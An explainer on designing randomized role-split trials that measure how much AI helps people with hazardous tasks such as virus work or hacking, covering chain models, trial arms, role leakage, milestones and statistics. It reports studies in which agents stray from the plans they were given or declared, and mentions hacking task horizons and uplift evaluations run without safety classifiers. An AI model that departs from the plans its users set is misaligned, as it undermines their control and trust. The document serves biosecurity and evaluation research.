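# Splitting roles between people and AI to find what limits a hazardous task

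## What a role split is and what it can show

A role split is a study design in which a person does one part of a task and an AI system does another, so researchers can see which part still fails. Researchers use it mainly to study hazardous tasks, such as reconstructing a virus or breaking into a computer network, and they test people on safer substitutes. They want to know what currently stops most people from finishing such a task, and whether AI removes that obstacle.

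Two kinds of result from 2025 show why this needs a special design. AI models had overtaken specialists on written questions. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that the best models scored up to 60% above the average for people with doctorates on more than 280 open-ended biology questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), only 5.2% of novices given the leading chatbots of 2025 finished the core workflow in a real laboratory, compared with 6.6% of novices who had only the internet. Either the novices lacked something other than answers, or the answers they got were worse than the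 test scores suggested.

### Randomized trials and control groups

The laboratory result comes from a randomized trial, an experiment that assigns people by chance to groups, called arms. One arm gets the thing being tested, and the other, the control group, goes without it. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in its plain-language summary *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that half of the 153 participants could use only the internet, while the other half could also use AI. Some studies add an AI-alone arm, in which the AI attempts the task without a person's help.

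The lottery matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be keener or better with computers, and might have done better even without AI. A lottery spreads these differences roughly evenly across the arms, so a large gap at the end probably comes from the AI. That gap is called uplift, the change in what people achieve with AI compared with similar people without it. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that the word is a slight misnomer, since some of these studies find no gain.

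In the laboratory trial, four of the 77 people with AI finished, compared with five of the 76 without it. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, which is what "not statistically significant" means. The AI may still have had an effect, because a real difference can go undetected when very few people in any group succeed. This is called a floor effect.

Comparing people with and without AI measures how much the AI helps overall. To find where attempts still fail, researchers have to divide the task into parts.

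### Four roles, two main splits

Most long tasks mix four kinds of work. An example is baking bread for the first time with an experienced friend on the phone. Supplying knowledge means providing facts and methods, for instance that very hot water kills yeast. Planning means deciding what to do and in what order, such as when to start the dough if the bread has to be ready by seven. Executing means carrying out the steps, here mixing, kneading and baking. Checking means judging whether a step worked, and so whether to go on, repeat it or start over.

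Knowledge and planning are easy to confuse because a good plan uses a lot of knowledge. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) separated the two by taking 20 decisions from real laboratory records, cutting each record off when the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and having AI agents choose instead. The two best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but they rarely picked the right next step without a hint. The scores may understate the agents' planning somewhat, because the criteria follow what the laboratory decided and a different choice is not always worse.

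Checking should be a separate role because results seldom make clear whether the work succeeded. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes everyday laboratory work as including failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations.

Studies use two main splits. In one, the AI supplies knowledge and a person does the work. In the other, a person plans and the AI does the work. The second split needs an agent, an AI system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, rather than a chatbot that only replies. This split suits hacking better than laboratory work because hacking happens entirely on computers.

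Keeping the roles apart takes effort. If the baker describes the dough and the friend answers "give it ten more minutes", the friend has started checking as well as advising. This is role leakage, in which a party with one role also does work that belongs to another. It also happens when an AI whose role is to carry out the person's plan corrects that plan. A researcher who misses the correction will credit the person with planning that the AI did.

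Outside a study, people have good reason to mix the roles. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps and shows that giving the AI a step that humans do better can be worthwhile if the AI is already doing the steps around it. A strict split is therefore better for locating a weakness than for predicting what somebody with free use of an AI would achieve.

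Novices may also be bad at elicitation, which means getting the best help an AI can give. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in biology benchmarks in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not recognise a wrong reply. According to METR, trials of this kind measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it.

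### Knowledge, tacit skill and long chains of steps

The bottleneck is the part of a task whose improvement would most raise the chance of overall success. Suppose the loaf fails because the baker used boiling water, and a one-sentence warning over the phone would have prevented it. The task is then knowledge-gated, meaning it fails mainly because the actor does not know what to do.

Suppose instead that the baker knows to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic, but can't tell by feel when it's ready. The baker lacks a tacit skill, a hands-on ability that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Even if the friend describes the feel of good dough at length, the baker may still stop too early.

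Suppose the task is now a wedding cake. The baker has done each step separately before, but the cake takes two days, and on the second morning the baker forgets the filling. This task is horizon-gated, which means it fails mainly because the actor cannot complete a long chain of steps. Even small error rates can cause this. A baker who gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake gets through 20 steps in a row only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%.

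A researcher could tell these cases apart by giving the baker a full recipe, then asking for single steps, and then for the whole cake. A baker who fails single steps even with the recipe probably lacks skill, while one who passes them all but can't finish the cake has trouble carrying out a long series of steps.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of tacit skill holds novices back in biology. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the main barrier for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge. They reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical ability, not in what someone can describe on paper. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term "tacit knowledge" groups together abilities of very different difficulty. They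 estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They also distinguish muscle memory from expert judgment that people could write down but mostly haven't.

AI might well help with the unwritten judgment. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes an experiment in which novice tutors worked from written guidelines, some drafted by an AI, that were meant to capture what expert tutors do without putting it into words. Kneading would be harder for AI to help with. If novices do learn basic skills within weeks, a trial's result depends partly on its length, because those who fail in the first month might succeed in the third.

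### The chain model

A simple piece of arithmetic shows how a bottleneck works and why it moves. Treat the task as a chain of three parts, each with its own probability of going right, and multiply:

chance of success = knowledge × planning × execution

As an invented example, suppose a novice has the right knowledge with probability 0.1, a workable plan with probability 0.6 and adequate execution with probability 0.5. The chance of success is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%. The table shows how that chance changes when help raises one or two of these probabilities to 0.9.

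| What improves | Knowledge | Planning | Execution | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Planning | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| Execution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Knowledge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge and planning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Knowledge and execution | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.486 |

At the start, knowledge is the bottleneck: raising it to 0.9 multiplies success by nine, while raising planning multiplies it by one and a half. Once knowledge is at 0.9, execution becomes the bottleneck. Raising execution from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.4 percentage points to the success rate when knowledge is at its starting level, and 21.6 points when knowledge is at 0.9.

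Economists know this pattern well. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, traces it to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and illustrates it with a cook who follows only most of a recipe. A harmless version already exists in scientific research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

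The model also implies a limit on how much advice can help. With planning at 0.6 and execution at 0.5, even perfect knowledge gives only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. This suggests one possible explanation for the 2025 puzzle, that AI had nearly solved the knowledge part and the novices were stuck on the rest. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives this explanation some support. It cites a study of computer-based tasks, with no bench work, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

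However, part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill in the laboratory trial was a lack of knowledge, because the AI had often given wrong advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task that began with choices made on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI arm with the right choices. Twelve succeeded at the task, so about 21% of those 56 seemed to have managed the hands-on part. On the new count, only 29 people had gone into their last attempt with choices that could have worked, which raises the hands-on rate to as much as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the AI made in the trial.

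### What the multiplication assumes

The example assumes that the three parts are independent and that their probabilities multiply. Multiplying is valid even without independence if each probability is defined as the chance that a stage succeeds given that every earlier stage succeeded. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for cyberattacks and defines its probabilities this way. The independence assumption is needed when researchers measure the parts separately, or change one number and leave the others fixed.

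Multiplying the average success rates can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose, leaving knowledge aside, that half the participants are careful people who get planning right 90% of the time and execution right 90% of the time, while the other half manage 30% and 10%. The averages are 60% and 50%, as in the table, and their product is 30%. But the careful half gets both parts right 81% of the time and the other half 3%, so the true average is 42%. Among people whose plan worked, execution succeeds 70% of the time, because most of them are from the careful half. A study that tests execution on everyone would therefore find a 50% success rate, while one that tests only people whose plan worked would find 70%, and both would be correct.

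Help with one part of a task can also change another. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who has a fixed amount of time and spends more of it on the remaining tasks when a machine takes one over. Similarly, a baker who no longer has to look things up can spend that time watching the oven, so holding execution at 0.5 while knowledge rises would understate the gain.

The chain model also assumes that each part either succeeds or fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) calls this a strong assumption in its own models. Some early stages of an attack can hardly fail outright, but how well the attacker does them changes the odds of success later. The chain model is best for comparing bottlenecks and much weaker for forecasting how many people would succeed.

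### Why the location of the bottleneck matters

A knowledge-gated hazard changes when models know more and can convey it to users. Tests of what models know, and of how well novices can use their answers, therefore give early warning. They give less warning once knowledge is no longer the bottleneck. In the table's numbers, going from 0.9 to perfect knowledge adds only three percentage points, even if the new test scores look impressive. UK AISI similarly says of its own question sets that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that a researcher with a doctorate gives.

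A horizon-gated hazard changes when agents can work longer without losing track of the task, and that ability has improved quickly. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models performed well above both trends. Over a year, the first rate would make tasks nearly three times as long, and the second nearly six times. A safety assessment that relies on agents failing partway through a long operation can therefore go out of date within months, even if the models learn no new facts about hacking.

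If the obstacle is tacit skill, better AI answers and longer-running agents don't remove it directly, though good advice may shorten the practice needed. The obstacle also depends on who is attempting the task. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skill that a novice lacks and may need only knowledge from a neighbouring field, so a bottleneck found among novices may not apply to experts.

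## Choosing the comparison groups

To find a bottleneck, researchers compare groups that differ in one role and are otherwise the same. A trial that gives chatbots to half its novices measures how much AI advice helps novices. Researchers would need another group to test whether skilled people make better use of the same advice, and another to test whether an AI agent gets further without a novice.

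### The possible arms

| Arm | Knowledge and plan | Execution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | Novice | Novice | Serves as the control group |
| AI advises | AI | Novice | Changes the advice and keeps the hands |
| AI executes | Novice | AI | Changes the hands and keeps the plan |
| AI alone | AI | AI | Takes the person out of both roles |
| Expert advises | Expert | Novice | Sets a ceiling for advice |
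| Expert executes a novice's plan | Novice | Expert | Removes lack of tacit skill |
| Expert executes an AI's plan | AI | Expert | Tests the AI's plan in skilled hands |

Hong and colleagues' trial had only two arms, internet-only and AI-advises. Few novices finished in either, and the trial could not show whether a human expert's advice would have helped more, or whether the AI's instructions would have worked if an expert had followed them.

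The expert-advises arm sets a practical ceiling on how much advice can help novices. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet and 7% with AI advice. If an expert's advice raises that only to 8%, better chatbots won't help novices much, and the obstacle is probably carrying out the steps. If it raises success to 40%, either the AI's advice was poor or the novices were bad at asking for it. The expert should answer through the same kind of chat window as the AI, because an expert at the bench could demonstrate techniques and catch mistakes that the novices never noticed. The ceiling isn't permanent, since a future AI might advise better than the expert.

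When an expert carries out a novice's plan, lack of tacit skill no longer affects the result. If the expert succeeds with a plan that failed when the novice tried it, the novice lacked skill. If the expert also fails, the plan was probably bad. The same reasoning applies when the expert follows an AI's plan.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 expert researchers to carry out research ideas about language models that came from either other experts or an AI. Before anyone did the work, reviewers expected the AI's ideas to be more effective, scoring them 6.0 out of 10 against 4.8 for the experts' ideas. Afterwards, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the experts' ideas still scored 4.8. The final gap could be due to chance, but scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas. A study that only rates plans on paper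 can therefore rank them wrongly.

### The two-by-two design

A two-by-two design varies whether a person or an AI supplies the knowledge and plan, and whether a person or an AI carries out the plan. The four combinations are the internet-only, AI-advises, AI-executes and AI-alone arms. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeed in each arm, for three invented sets of results.

| What the pattern points to | Neither role AI | AI advice only | AI execution only | Both roles AI | Interaction |
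|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 5 | 7 | 55 | 60 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 5 | 45 | 8 | 60 | 12 |
| Both needed | 5 | 8 | 9 | 60 | 48 |

In the execution row, AI advice adds 2 percentage points and AI execution adds 50. In the knowledge row, AI advice adds 40 points and AI execution adds 3. In the both-needed row, neither alone adds more than 4 points, but an AI with both roles succeeds 60% of the time.

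The last column gives the interaction, which is how much the two changes achieve together beyond the sum of their separate gains:

interaction = both − advice only − execution only + neither

- Execution: 60 − 7 − 55 + 5 = 3 points
- Knowledge: 60 − 45 − 8 + 5 = 12 points
- Both needed: 60 − 8 − 9 + 5 = 48 points

A study that tests AI in only one role would miss the case where a large uplift requires AI both to advise and to execute. With 75 people per arm, a team that tested only AI advice would see about four successes without it and six with it. A team that tested only AI execution would see about four without it and seven with it. Either team could reasonably report no clear uplift, but would badly underestimate the uplift from an AI that has both roles.

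Adding an AI-alone arm guards against this mistake without requiring extra participants. But measuring the interaction precisely takes about four times the sample needed to measure a simple difference between arms, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers can use fewer participants with a crossover design, in which each person works under several conditions in turn, as in one three-group study of attack planning.

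The chain model predicts a positive interaction in percentage points whenever AI improves both parts, so finding one is not surprising. If multiplication fully explained the results, the success rate with both roles would equal advice only × execution only ÷ neither. That gives 77% for the execution row, 72% for the knowledge row and 14% for the both-needed row. The actual rate of 60% is below the predictions for the execution and knowledge rows but more than four times the prediction for the both-needed row, so something other than multiplication must contribute there.

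If people do badly with the AI's plans, the AI may be writing plans that only an AI can carry out, for example by trying thousands of variants. The handover may also lower the success rate, because some of the planner's reasoning may get lost when a plan passes between a person and an AI. The internet-only and AI-alone arms have no handover, since one party does everything. Researchers can test the effect of the handover by having one novice write a plan for another novice, and one copy of the AI write a plan for a fresh copy that sees only the document. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time alone but the fresh copy succeeds only 15% of the time, the handover is a large part of the problem.

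### Role leakage

The main threat to these comparisons is role leakage, where an AI or person assigned only to execute a plan also draws on their own knowledge and judgment. In the execution row, the agent succeeds 55% of the time with the novices' plans and 60% with its own, but it would produce the same figures if it ignored the novices' plans almost completely. In that case, the 50-point gain might come as much from the AI's planning as from its execution.

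Agents don't always follow their instructions. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix real software bugs. The standard plan told the agents to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and check the patch. Compliance varied by model, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. When the researchers removed the plan, the agents fell back on workflows from their training, so an agent given no plan still brings its own way of working to the task.

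The person can write out the whole plan before the agent starts, and the researchers then freeze it. This records what the person contributed but doesn't make the agent follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often strayed even from plans they had written themselves. On one set of web tasks, the model DeepSeek-V4 carried out its planned steps in order in 39% of runs with four or five steps, and in 10% of runs with eight to ten. Runs counted as in order even if the agent took extra actions between the planned steps, and an agent could add its own ideas through those actions.

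Freezing the plan stops the planner from reacting to surprises. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long-running agents, cites an experiment in which agents that planned everything in advance used a third to half as much text as agents that replanned at every step, and were just as accurate. But those were well-defined data tasks, and the agents could still replan when necessary. For laboratory work or hacking, a fairer rule would let only the person revise the written plan, at set points.

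Researchers can tell the executor to do exactly what the plan says and to stop if a step is impossible. Reminders help somewhat. When Liu and colleagues repeated the standard plan every five steps, the agents departed from it less and fixed more bugs. Software can also control the order of work directly. Oota and colleagues found that this raised success from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on bug fixing. The best version for household tasks tried several plans and kept the best attempt, so closer adherence to the plan doesn't explain the whole gain. These controls can change both whose plan an agent follows and how well it executes.

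A bad plan also hurts the performance of a literal executor more than that of an agent that can change the plan. In the bug-fixing runs, agents given a poor plan did worse than agents given none. That sensitivity helps measure the planner, but results from a literal executor will understate what a novice could do with an ordinary agent that fixes the plan as it goes. Running the agent both with and without freedom to change the plan gives an estimate of how much its corrections add.

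Researchers can give the same plan to different executors, such as an expert and an AI agent. If the agent succeeds with plans that fail when the expert carries them out, it has probably repaired them, though it may just be better at execution. Planting a harmless mistake in the plan helps to separate these explanations. For example, a baker who adds yeast to a bread recipe that omits it is doing some of the planning.

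Auditors can compare the plan with a log of what the executor did. Liu and colleagues score the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share that came in the right order, and how far the agent avoided unplanned kinds of action. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three scores. For example, a run might cover all four phases and add nothing unplanned, but start reproducing the bug before looking at the code. Three of the four phases are in order, so the overall score is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.91.

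However, an agent can get a perfect score even when the plan doesn't say where the bug is or how to fix it, and the agent has to work that out itself. Auditors therefore have to trace who made each important decision. Suppose 55 of 100 attempts succeed, and auditors find that in 35 of those the agent replaced a step that would have failed. Then only 20% of attempts succeeded on the novice's plan, and AI execution added 15 percentage points rather than 50. This correction depends on how well the auditors judge which steps would have failed.

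People who execute an AI's plan are harder to audit because their thinking isn't logged. Si and colleagues let researchers change experimental details but not the proposed method, and reviewed a written list of every change. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to the experts' ideas and 3.1 to the AI's. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from rated the projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, at 6.5 and 6.4 out of 10. The similar scores support a fair comparison between the two sources, but scores this far below 10 suggest that the executors contributed something to both.

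The team also dropped one project because the idea was so vague that the researcher had to invent the method. A role-split study would do better to count such a case as a planning failure, since otherwise the worst plans disappear from the results. In laboratory work, observers can supply part of the missing record. Romero-Severson and colleagues, for example, noted how their novices dealt with the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another.

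A stricter way to prevent leakage is to use knowledge that the AI can't already have. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models an invented dictionary that assigned numbers to words, told them which words to look up, and asked for a running total. This left nothing to plan or remember from training. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the open models in the main test fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before answering did much better, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps. The test isolates execution well, but adding numbers requires none of the judgement needed to execute most real tasks.

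Other evaluations are designed to mix the roles. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a test of agents in professional software, has one mode in which a human expert takes over to correct the agent, and another in which the agent can ask the expert to perform a step. Both modes resemble ordinary working arrangements, but they don't fit into a two-by-two design because a success could come from the person's execution or the agent's.

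### Expert hands and laboratory robots

Physical tasks rarely allow an AI-executes arm because a language model cannot do physical work on its own. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* describes agents as increasingly good at long-term planning and at working through robots, but still weak at hands-on manipulation, ambiguous physical feedback and open-ended troubleshooting. By contrast, the research organisation RAND has retested hacking tasks with agents.

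Laboratory studies can instead have experts carry out the plan. This shows whether the plan works when someone competent executes it, but not what an AI would achieve as the executor. Experts may also correct small errors in the plan without noticing.

In OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), scientists carried out GPT-5's changes to a routine procedure in a harmless test system. The prompts were fixed, and the scientists gave the model no guidance beyond clarifying questions, which kept human ideas out of the planning reasonably well.

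The project also compared people with a robot on two versions of the procedure, the standard one and a version modified by GPT-5. The modified version did 2.39 times as well as the standard one when people ran it, and 2.13 times as well when the robot did. But the robot's absolute yield was only about a tenth of what people got. A robot may therefore rank plans correctly but fall short of a pass mark that people would reach with the same plan.

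Robots also carry out mistaken instructions that a person might catch. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes a robotic laboratory directed by GPT-5, where a unit-conversion error left one plate with only two sugars, so it produced no protein. People still had to oversee protocol improvements and reagent handling, so even this laboratory would not count as an AI-alone arm. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems still facing automated biology. A run may fail because of any of these rather than a bad plan.

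Using a robot changes the task as well, because programming replaces much of the manual work. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, AI models outdid human experts most consistently at coding. A good result with a robot may therefore reflect the AI's programming skill, and it gives little idea of how much the AI would help a novice at an ordinary bench.

### What the control group can use

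An uplift figure depends on what the control group had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists four options: no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice. It recommends that researchers justify their choice and keep the interfaces the same apart from the AI, so that they don't mistake the effect of a better screen layout for the effect of the AI's advice.

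*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting evaluations (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), cites a definition that measures uplift against existing tools such as internet search. That baseline was clearer before search engines began putting AI summaries above their results. "Internet only" can now mean the web with AI removed or the web as it is, with AI included.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries and the websites of AI companies for the control group, on both the devices and the network. Participants could read forums but not post, and could not use email or messaging to ask for help. Four of the 76 people in the control group later reported occasional AI use, but excluding them did not change any conclusion. Comparing against a control group without AI measures how much AI adds in total, but fewer people now use the internet this way. If the summaries are left on, the comparison measures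 how much a chatbot adds to an ordinary search. The uplift will usually be smaller, because the control group already gets some AI help.

Secret AI use in the control group also lowers the measured uplift. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 45%, and a fifth of the control group uses it anyway. The control group's success rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 45% = 13%, and the measured uplift falls from 40 points to 32. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested addressing this with restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit breaking the rules.

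Last year's model is often the better control when a company is deciding whether to release a new one. Anyone who might misuse the new model can probably use the old one already, so the decision depends on what the new one adds. But using only last year's model as the control can hide a large increase in risk that builds up over several releases, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. For example, if 10% of novices succeed without AI and four yearly models raise this to 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%, each model adds only 4 percentage points to the one before, but together they add 16. A trial with three arms (no AI, last year's model and the new model) would measure both the increase since last year and the total increase over no AI.

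The model can also change during the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Everyone in the AI arm got access at the same time, so the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it applies to a changing set of models, not a single one. One interviewee also saw a model start refusing more requests after an unannounced update, and an agent that refuses a step can look like it is unable to do it. Hong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

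### From result pattern to verdict

The figures in brackets are invented success rates, in the order neither role AI, AI advice only, AI execution only, both.

| Result pattern | Verdict | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI execution helps a lot and AI advice little (5, 7, 55, 60) | Execution is the bottleneck | The agent repaired or ignored the novices' plans |
| AI advice helps a lot and AI execution little (5, 45, 8, 60) | Knowledge is the bottleneck | The advising AI also checked the novices' work, or the novices corrected its advice |
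| Each helps little alone, but both together help a lot (5, 8, 9, 60) | The task needs both | The plan lost information when it passed between person and AI |
| All four arms do badly (5, 6, 6, 7) | AI removes no important obstacle | The task was too hard to show differences, or poor elicitation or refusals held the AI back |
| AI advice to a person beats AI alone (5, 45, 8, 20) | People add something the AI lacks, such as checking | The agent had worse tools or less time than the people |
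| Internet-only and AI-advises arms do equally well (60, 61) | AI advice adds little | The control group used AI, or the task was too easy |
| Novices do much better with an expert's advice than with an AI's | The AI's advice is the limit | The expert also checked the work, or novices ask people better questions |
| An expert succeeds with a plan that fails for novices | Novices lack tacit skill | The expert corrected the plan without saying so |
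| An expert also fails with the AI's plan | The AI's plan is the limit | The expert followed it too literally, or lacked equipment that it assumed |

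## Measuring progress step by step and choosing the sample size

Suppose 100 people try to make the wedding cake with AI advice and 100 try without it, and five finish in each group. Without advice, most people give up while working out a recipe. With advice, most get as far as stacking the tiers, and then the cake collapses. The success rate is 5% in both groups, so it doesn't show that the advice helped people get past the recipe but not past stacking the tiers. To find the bottleneck, researchers need to record how far each person got.

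### Setting milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that someone else can check, such as dough that has doubled in size. "Understands the recipe" is a poor milestone because nobody can observe it. Milestones should also come in a fixed order, so that anyone who has reached the third has passed the first two. This is easier if they describe results and leave the method open, since McCaslin and colleagues point out that people can often do the same laboratory task in several ways. For example, people who kneaded by hand could not meet a milestone that specified a stand mixer.

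Graders should not know which arm the work came from, because a grader who expects AI to help may score unclear results in its users' favor. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, two couriers who knew the participants' arms collected the samples but took no part in grading. The team then mixed samples from both arms before testing them.

Written work is harder to grade blind because graders may recognize an AI's style. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had experts grade each part of participants' attack plans without knowing who had used a model. The experts scored accuracy and completeness, and estimated the chance that each part would succeed. These estimates are weaker evidence than a measured sample because nobody carries out the plans. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled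 Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends shuffling the work, removing identifying data and checking how well graders agree.

Researchers should fix the milestones before the trial starts, or they may choose the ones that give the result they expected. Hong and colleagues lowered one success threshold after their trial ended, because the materials they had supplied made the original too demanding. But they did so before the analysts knew who was in which arm, so they could not have picked a threshold that favoured one arm. The guidelines ask researchers who change a measure to report the results under both versions.

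The spacing of milestones also matters. Hong and colleagues found that their milestones came too late in each task to distinguish people who had made good early progress from people who had barely started. When they later divided the tasks into finer steps, the AI arm was ahead at almost all of them.

### Four measures of progress

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Final success | Whether AI changes the outcome that matters | Almost everyone may fail |
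| Furthest step reached | Where people stop | Some steps are much harder than others |
| Time to completion | Whether AI speeds people up | The average leaves out people who never finish |
| Number of attempts | How much work people waste | People may make few attempts because they gave up |

Average completion times can mislead if they include only people who finish. Suppose that in a 40-day trial, 10 of 100 people without AI finish, all on day 20. Of 100 people with AI, 10 finish on day 20 and another 20 on day 35. Finishers average 20 days without AI and 30 days with it, so AI seems to slow people down, even though it helped 20 more people finish. Counting everyone who didn't finish as taking the full 40 days gives averages of 38 days without AI and 37 with it. Hong and colleagues used a measure of this kind. Because their participants could work on several tasks at once, they treated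 the time taken on one task as a sign of overall efficiency, not of speed at that task.

Attempts and time also affect final success. A person with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. An AI that only helps people start again sooner can therefore raise the success rate without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

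The guidelines advise choosing one primary outcome in advance and treating the rest as secondary. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of four subgroups runs 48 tests. Even if the AI has no effect, the team should expect two or three of those tests to look significant at the usual 5% threshold.

### The error of comparing only people who reach a step

Comparing how many people got past a step can mislead researchers if they count only those who reached it. Here is an invented trial with two steps.

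| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 100 | 100 |
| Reached step two | 20 | 60 |
| Finished | 10 | 18 |
| Finished, as a share of those who reached step two | 50% | 30% |
| Finished, as a share of everyone | 10% | 18% |

Among people who reached step two, 50% of the controls finished but only 30% of the AI users did. This gap may reflect who reached step two rather than any harm from the AI. Random assignment made the two full groups of 100 comparable, but not the 20 controls and 60 AI users who reached step two. Those controls got there without AI and are probably the most able people in their arm, while the AI may have brought weaker people to the same point.

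Suppose the AI arm also contains 20 people who would have reached step two without help, and that 10 of them (50%) finish, the same rate as in the control arm. The other 40 people reached step two only because of the AI, and eight of them (20%) finish. The overall rate is then 18 out of 60, or 30%, even though the AI made no one worse at step two.

The data would also fit a harmful AI. If the AI never stops anyone from reaching step two, about 20 of the 60 would have got there without it, but nobody can tell which 20. Anywhere from none to 18 of them may have finished, so their success rate at step two could be anything from 0% to 90%, compared with 50% in the control arm. The table cannot show whether the AI helped or hurt them.

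The simplest remedy is intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone the lottery assigned, even those who dropped out or ignored the AI. The guidelines make it the primary analysis. In the example, it compares 10% with 18%. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as not having finished. For one task, growing cells, this gave success rates of 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among regular attenders alone, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but it is less reliable because having AI may have affected who kept coming.

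Analysing everyone gives a fair answer about the whole task but little information about where people stopped. An ordinal model captures more of this because it uses the furthest step each person reached. Its result is usually an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who reach a step divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds in the AI arm divided by the odds in the control arm. In the example, the odds of reaching step two are 60 to 40 with AI and 20 to 80 without, so the odds ratio is 6. The odds of finishing are 18 to 82 with AI and 10 to 90 without, so the ratio is about 2.

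The common version of this model, which Hong and colleagues used, assumes the same odds ratio at every step. Here it would combine the 6 and the 2 into one figure and hide that most of the gain came early, as it did in RAND's hacking trial. Researchers should report the share of each full arm that reached each step alongside the model's result.

Neither method isolates the AI's effect at step two, but researchers can do so by starting randomly chosen people at that step with finished work from step one. In the example, they would give a finished first step to 100 new people in each arm. If the AI makes no difference at step two, about the same number should finish in both arms. McCaslin and colleagues describe a related design that focuses on hands-on skill by giving participants a clear protocol. However, the supplied work may be better than what participants would have made, and people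 who skip step one miss the practice it gives.

Hong and colleagues did this only partly. They supplied some materials so that failing one task did not always block a later one, but participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could attempt virus production. Participants also chose which tasks to work on, and some tasks became available later than others. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that the results do not cleanly show how much the AI helped with each task.

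### How many people a trial needs

In the example, 18 people finished with AI and 10 without, a gap that chance alone could produce. Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which leaves a one-in-five risk of missing the effect.

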